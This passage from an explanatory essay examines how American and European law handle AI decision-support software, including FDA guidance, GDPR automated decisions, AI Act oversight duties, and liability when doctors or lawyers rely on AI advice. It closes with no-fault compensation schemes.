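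The most visible change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. Such software still fails criterion three and is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA calls this policy enforcement discretion and could withdraw it without asking Congress, because the law has not changed.

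The guidance also moves time pressure from criterion three to criterion four. *An Overview of Clinical Decision Support Software* (Friedman, 2024) describes a 2023 petition to the FDA that argued for this reading. The change makes sense because an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation, but the doctor lacks the time to review it. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias.

The agency illustrates the new policy with a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart attacks and similar events, and with two variations on it:

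| Program | FDA's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Doesn't intend to enforce the rules | One appropriate output, which the professional can review |
| Also uses genetic variants with no established relevance | Regulates it as a device | Fails criteria one and two |
| Uses the original information but predicts risk in the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device | Fails criterion four |

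Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said at a public briefing in March, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that a professional using the 24-hour version wouldn't have enough time to consider the basis of the prediction. He added that a prediction of harm within 24 hours doesn't automatically fail. Software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm remains a device, partly because it also leaves the professional too little time to consider the basis of its output.

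The guidance applies a sound principle to urgent software: if the professional has no time to check the advice, someone else should check the system beforehand. But lack of knowledge can prevent a review as completely as lack of time, and the guidance addresses this mainly by asking makers to supply information.

The policy on single recommendations has a similar weakness. In another of the FDA's examples, a program recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. An infectious disease specialist would know whether other drugs were suitable, but a doctor without that knowledge could not tell from the screen whether the program had overlooked any.

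### What the maker intends

The criteria concern what the maker intends the software to do. Evans and Ossorio point out that the software doesn't have to succeed in explaining its recommendations to doctors. In practice, the maker's own statements about its intention tend to be decisive. The software usually keeps its exemption even if doctors follow recommendations they don't understand and the maker knows this.

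Evans and Ossorio see one way for the FDA to refuse the exemption. A company can't credibly claim to intend something impossible. If a program is so opaque that its intended users are unlikely to understand the basis for its recommendations, the agency could reject the maker's claim that it intends them to. The FDA would then need a standard for telling opaque software from understandable software. They suggest that makers could give the program's output to a panel of doctors and ask whether it makes sense to them.

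Eight years later, the FDA still has no fixed test of this kind. At the March briefing, it said that it may request evidence from usability testing if it doubts that software meets criterion four, but that it has no specific recommendations on what such testing should show. Asked about language models, the FDA said that software built on one may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review.

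An explanation can make sense to a doctor and still support a wrong answer, so a panel would also need a harder task than the one Evans and Ossorio proposed, such as rejecting recommendations known to be wrong.

Australia requires less. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* explains that since 2021 the country's regulator has exempted decision support software from registration if it meets three conditions, one of which is that its maker doesn't intend it to replace a professional's clinical judgement. None of the conditions concerns whether the professional can review the basis of the advice.

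### Patients and chatbots

Criterion three covers only recommendations to health care professionals, so the exemption can't apply to software that advises patients or their caregivers. One of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates an insulin dose from a diabetic patient's meal, blood sugar and planned exercise. It fails criterion three because a patient uses it, and criterion four because the decision is urgent.

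This follows from the reasoning behind the exemption. Congress exempted some software from FDA oversight because a trained person would stand between the program and the patient, and a patient using a program at home has no one in that role. The agency does leave some low-risk health software unregulated under other policies. According to *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, the FDA's early drafts on decision support had a separate category for patient software, which the agency later merged with the category for professional software.

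General-purpose chatbots fit this scheme badly. The man with the sudden headache can ask one for medical advice, but whether it is a medical device depends on its intended use. Thorogood, Touré and colleagues (2018) explain in *Genetic database software as medical devices* that the FDA infers intended use from labels, advertising and other statements, and from how people use the product with the maker's knowledge. A company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant and warns users not to rely on it for diagnosis has a reasonable argument that it isn't selling a medical device, though its customers may still ask about their symptoms every day.

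The March briefing set out no separate rule for such chatbots. In the January guidance, the FDA says only that it will add more examples to its existing policies as decision support for patients develops. American law therefore regulates a simple program that calculates insulin doses more closely than a chatbot that answers almost any medical question.

### Medical software in Europe

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that a doctor can check. In 2017, its Court of Justice considered a program that helped doctors write prescriptions. According to Thorogood and colleagues, the court concluded that a function is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect unsuitable drugs, interactions or excessive doses. The FDA lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies among the functions that can be exempt from regulation. The same warning system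 could therefore be regulated as a medical device in the EU but not in the United States.

Europe classifies such software mainly by how much harm a mistake could do. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Higher classes face stricter checks before sale. This avoids some of the difficulty with independent review, because more dangerous software gets closer scrutiny whether or not a doctor could catch its errors.

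The difficulty also arises where the rules distinguish between informing a decision and driving it. According to the same article, this distinction is based on the maker's stated purpose, while a system's actual influence depends on how people behave.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. Organisations that use an exception must still protect the person's rights, which normally include getting a human to intervene, giving their point of view and contesting the decision.

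An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities anticipated this, and their guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful. The person needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data (quoted in Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, 2021).

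The Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the law in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what it held about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decisions.

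The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, people couldn't use Article 22 against the agency that had effectively decided, and the lender often couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

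In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority but the credit agency had real authority, and the court looked at the latter. The Polish job centres were similar, since clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. The judgment doesn't automatically make such a profile unlawful, because a national law might authorise it, but it makes a clerk's signature a weak defence.

The "draws strongly" test sets no numerical threshold, and it can't distinguish blind acceptance from justified acceptance, because a lender that understood the scores perfectly and found them excellent would also draw strongly on them. This matters less for the applicant, because the judgment mainly gives them rights against the company that produced the score. In February 2025, in a case about someone refused a mobile phone contract over a credit assessment, the court added that people can demand an intelligible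 explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complex formula is not enough.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further and specifies what the overseer should be able to do. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the act names. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

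A stricter rule applies to most systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The second check helps most if the two people's mistakes are independent. If each would accept 20% of false matches, both would then accept only 4% of them. But if the two photographs look alike, the second person will probably make the same mistake as the first.

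The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much when the duties do apply. The Pakistani doctors who had spent 20 hours learning about language models still scored lower when the advice contained planted errors. The requirement to choose competent overseers looks more useful, because an organisation could meet it by testing them.

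California has a 2026 law on firing decisions that AI makes alone. How much such a law protects workers depends on what "alone" means. Suppose a program recommends 50 dismissals and a manager approves them all in ten minutes, or 12 seconds each. The manager has formally made every decision, which would satisfy a court that looked only for a human signature. A court that followed the reasoning in the SCHUFA case would ask how strongly the manager had drawn on the recommendations.

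### Ben Green's criticism

The policy researcher Ben Green (2022) made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without a person, while others require that officials keep their discretion or be meaningfully involved. Green argues that all of them rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably.

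He thinks the policies can also make matters worse. A government that wants to use a flawed algorithm can point to the official who reviews its output, and the public may accept a system it would otherwise have rejected. When the system fails, the official takes the blame instead of the people who chose and built it.

A law can require effective oversight without assuming that it exists. On this reading, a hiring system that nobody can effectively oversee doesn't meet Article 14, and a regulator could keep it off the market. A human reviewer can also be useful without being able to judge the system's expertise. An official who interviews someone may learn that the computer has the person's address wrong, or may hear a reason for an exception that the form had no room for.

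That reply is convincing only if somebody tests whether the overseers reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. But the makers of most high-risk systems on the act's list will assess their own compliance, and they have little reason to look for evidence that their customers can't supervise the product.

Green's own proposal is fairly close to this reply. He would have government agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they start. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from the official at the screen, where existing policies mostly put it.

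### Liability for following or rejecting advice

A patient who suffers harm usually has to show negligence to get compensation. In England, as Holm and colleagues explain, a doctor whose decision turns out badly isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept the decision as proper and the court finds a logical basis for that opinion.

This has an odd effect on doctors who use AI. Suppose a doctor had to choose between the usual treatment and an unusual one, and harmed the patient by choosing the wrong one. A simple application of the standard gives these results:

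| AI recommended | Doctor chose | Right treatment | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | Usual treatment | Unusual | No |
| Usual treatment | Unusual treatment | Usual | Yes |
| Unusual treatment | Usual treatment | Unusual | No |
| Unusual treatment | Unusual treatment | Usual | Yes |

The AI's recommendation makes no difference to whether a doctor is liable. A doctor who wants to avoid being sued should choose the usual treatment every time and use the AI only to confirm it. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen reached much the same conclusion about American law in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The dermatologists and endoscopists described earlier already ignored a good deal of correct advice, and fear of liability gives doctors another reason to ignore it.

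This would change if following a particular system became normal practice. A doctor who rejected its advice would then depart from the usual standard, and might be legally safer following advice they suspected was wrong.

Holm and colleagues give the example of a less experienced user, a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who sees a patient with chest pain. Her department's guideline directs her to consult an AI system, which she reasonably believes diagnoses chest pain better than the average heart specialist. It gives condition A a probability of 76%, condition B 13%, and eight others a combined 11%. The symptoms fit A, so she starts the treatment for A. The patient has condition E, for which that treatment is dangerous.

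Under the usual principles, the doctor is negligent if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. Yet her employer told her to use the system, gave her little time and taught her to trust it. If the percentages were accurate, she would also be wrong about 24 of every 100 such patients even if she always chose the most likely diagnosis. Holm and colleagues think doctors in her position are usually not negligent, unless the advice is obviously flawed.

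That seems fair to the doctor but leaves the patient with nobody to sue. Holm and colleagues point out that accurate systems should reduce the number of harmed patients while making it harder for each of them to get compensation.

### The moral crumple zone

The junior doctor's position is an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the people who operate an automated system can protect the system in a similar way, by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over.

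One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the plane. Public discussion focused on their errors. She points to the automation that had flown the plane until then, which left pilots with little practice and returned control to them at the most difficult moment.

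The idea doesn't excuse every operator, because some have real control and use it badly. A useful test is whether the operator could have caught the mistake with the time, information and training they had. In the account of Lavender, the soldier with 20 seconds per target could have caught some mistakes but not others, so blaming him for all of them would protect whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough.

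Blame and payment can also fall on different parties. In England, a harmed patient can sue the hospital trust that employs the doctor, so the doctor may lose their reputation without paying compensation.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers who file invented citations have a much weaker excuse, because they could have caught the mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers had submitted a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He said that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

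Such cases have since become common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. He had recorded more than 500 by the end of 2025, and courts have issued many more since. The total includes cases in which people represented themselves and cases in which the court only gave a warning, so it isn't a count of punished lawyers.

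In a 2025 English case, a solicitor had filed a document with 45 citations, 18 of which were to cases that did not exist. He had relied on research his client had done using AI, and neither of them had looked up the cases. This reversed the usual relationship, in which a client relies on a lawyer because the client can't judge the law.

Strict treatment makes sense for these mistakes. Looking up a citation takes minutes, needs no specialist knowledge, and is part of the job. The junior doctor had no comparable check for the diagnosis. The right treatment is less clear when a cited case is real but the AI has misjudged its importance, since a lawyer new to the field might study the case carefully and still not notice the error.

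### Disclaimers and the makers' responsibility

Makers usually say that the user is responsible. Friedman collected statements from the approved descriptions of medical software, the earliest from 2014. One program for intensive care provides predictions "for reference only", and its description warns against treating patients based on them alone. An aid for diagnosing autism comes with the condition that it isn't a stand-alone diagnostic device. Makers of general chatbots also tell users to check important answers.

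A disclaimer is useful if it tells people something they can act on, such as that a program hasn't been tested on children. A general instruction to verify the advice doesn't enable anyone to do so. In American medicine, it can also shift liability. Evans and Ossorio explain that if a label calls for independent review, a doctor who relies mainly on the software is using it "off-label", in a way the maker didn't intend. This is legal, but the doctor is then generally liable for injuries. The same instruction can therefore keep a program outside FDA oversight and protect its maker from patients' injury claims.

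Some writers think makers should carry more of the responsibility. *The wizard behind the curtain* rejects the comparison between an expert system and a medical textbook. Readers can see a textbook's reasoning and apply it to the patient themselves, whereas an expert system applies its knowledge to the individual patient by a process that the user generally can't inspect.

Courts don't always accept a company's claim that it isn't responsible for its software. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline's actual policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. It saw no reason why the customer should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than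 another.

That case was simple because the airline had written the policy and could have made the chatbot match it. Holm and colleagues explain that an injured patient would find it much harder to win against the maker of a medical system. To show negligence, the patient would have to prove that the maker should have foreseen the harm, and even the designers may not be able to explain how the system reached its answer.

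Product liability law requires proof that a defect caused harm, but not proof of negligence. A system isn't defective just because it is sometimes wrong. Holm and colleagues imagine two systems that each detect 97% of patients with a dangerous cancer. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree about roughly six of every 100 such patients. One system might well have caught a patient the other missed, even though both are equally good. The law fits better when a system fails systematically, for example by missing skin cancer more often on dark skin.

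Some courts have doubted whether software on its own counts as a product. The EU's new product liability directive explicitly includes software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It also allows courts to presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A patient would still have to show that the system was probably defective, not just that it was wrong in their case.

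A maker can also accept liability voluntarily, as the maker of the autonomous eye test did by contract.

### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues propose a no-fault compensation scheme, under which a patient has to show only that the outcome of their care was unexpected and that it harmed them. The junior doctor's patient would qualify without anyone having to establish why the system was wrong, whether the doctor should have noticed, or whether another system would have done better.

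New Zealand has had a public compensation scheme since 1974. It covers all personal injury, including injury from medical treatment, and people who are covered can't sue for damages. A patient applies to a public body, whose staff gather the evidence and issue a decision that the patient can appeal. To qualify, the patient must have an injury that the treatment caused and that wasn't a necessary part or ordinary consequence of it. General taxes and levies on workers fund compensation for treatment injuries. From 1992 until a reform in 2005, patients also had to show a medical error. Since that reform, more patients have received compensation and the cost has risen.

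Concern about cost is what most often stops other countries from adopting such a scheme. A scheme also has to define which outcomes are unexpected, and this is hard for a missed diagnosis. If an AI overlooks a cancer, the harm comes from the disease rather than from a treatment, so the scheme has to estimate how the patient would have fared if someone had found the cancer in time.

Another objection is that people may take less care if they aren't liable for their mistakes. Holm and colleagues answer that the fund could recover money from makers whose design or manufacturing had caused the harm. The fund, rather than the patient, would then have to prove the cause, but it would have the staff, the money and the records of many similar cases. If it had paid 200 people for the same missed diagnosis, it would have good reason to suspect a fault in the system, which a single patient couldn't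 tell from an unlucky error.

The proposal covers only systems that advise health care professionals. It excludes systems that make decisions themselves and systems that patients use directly, so it would not help someone who followed a chatbot's advice to lie down in a dark room.
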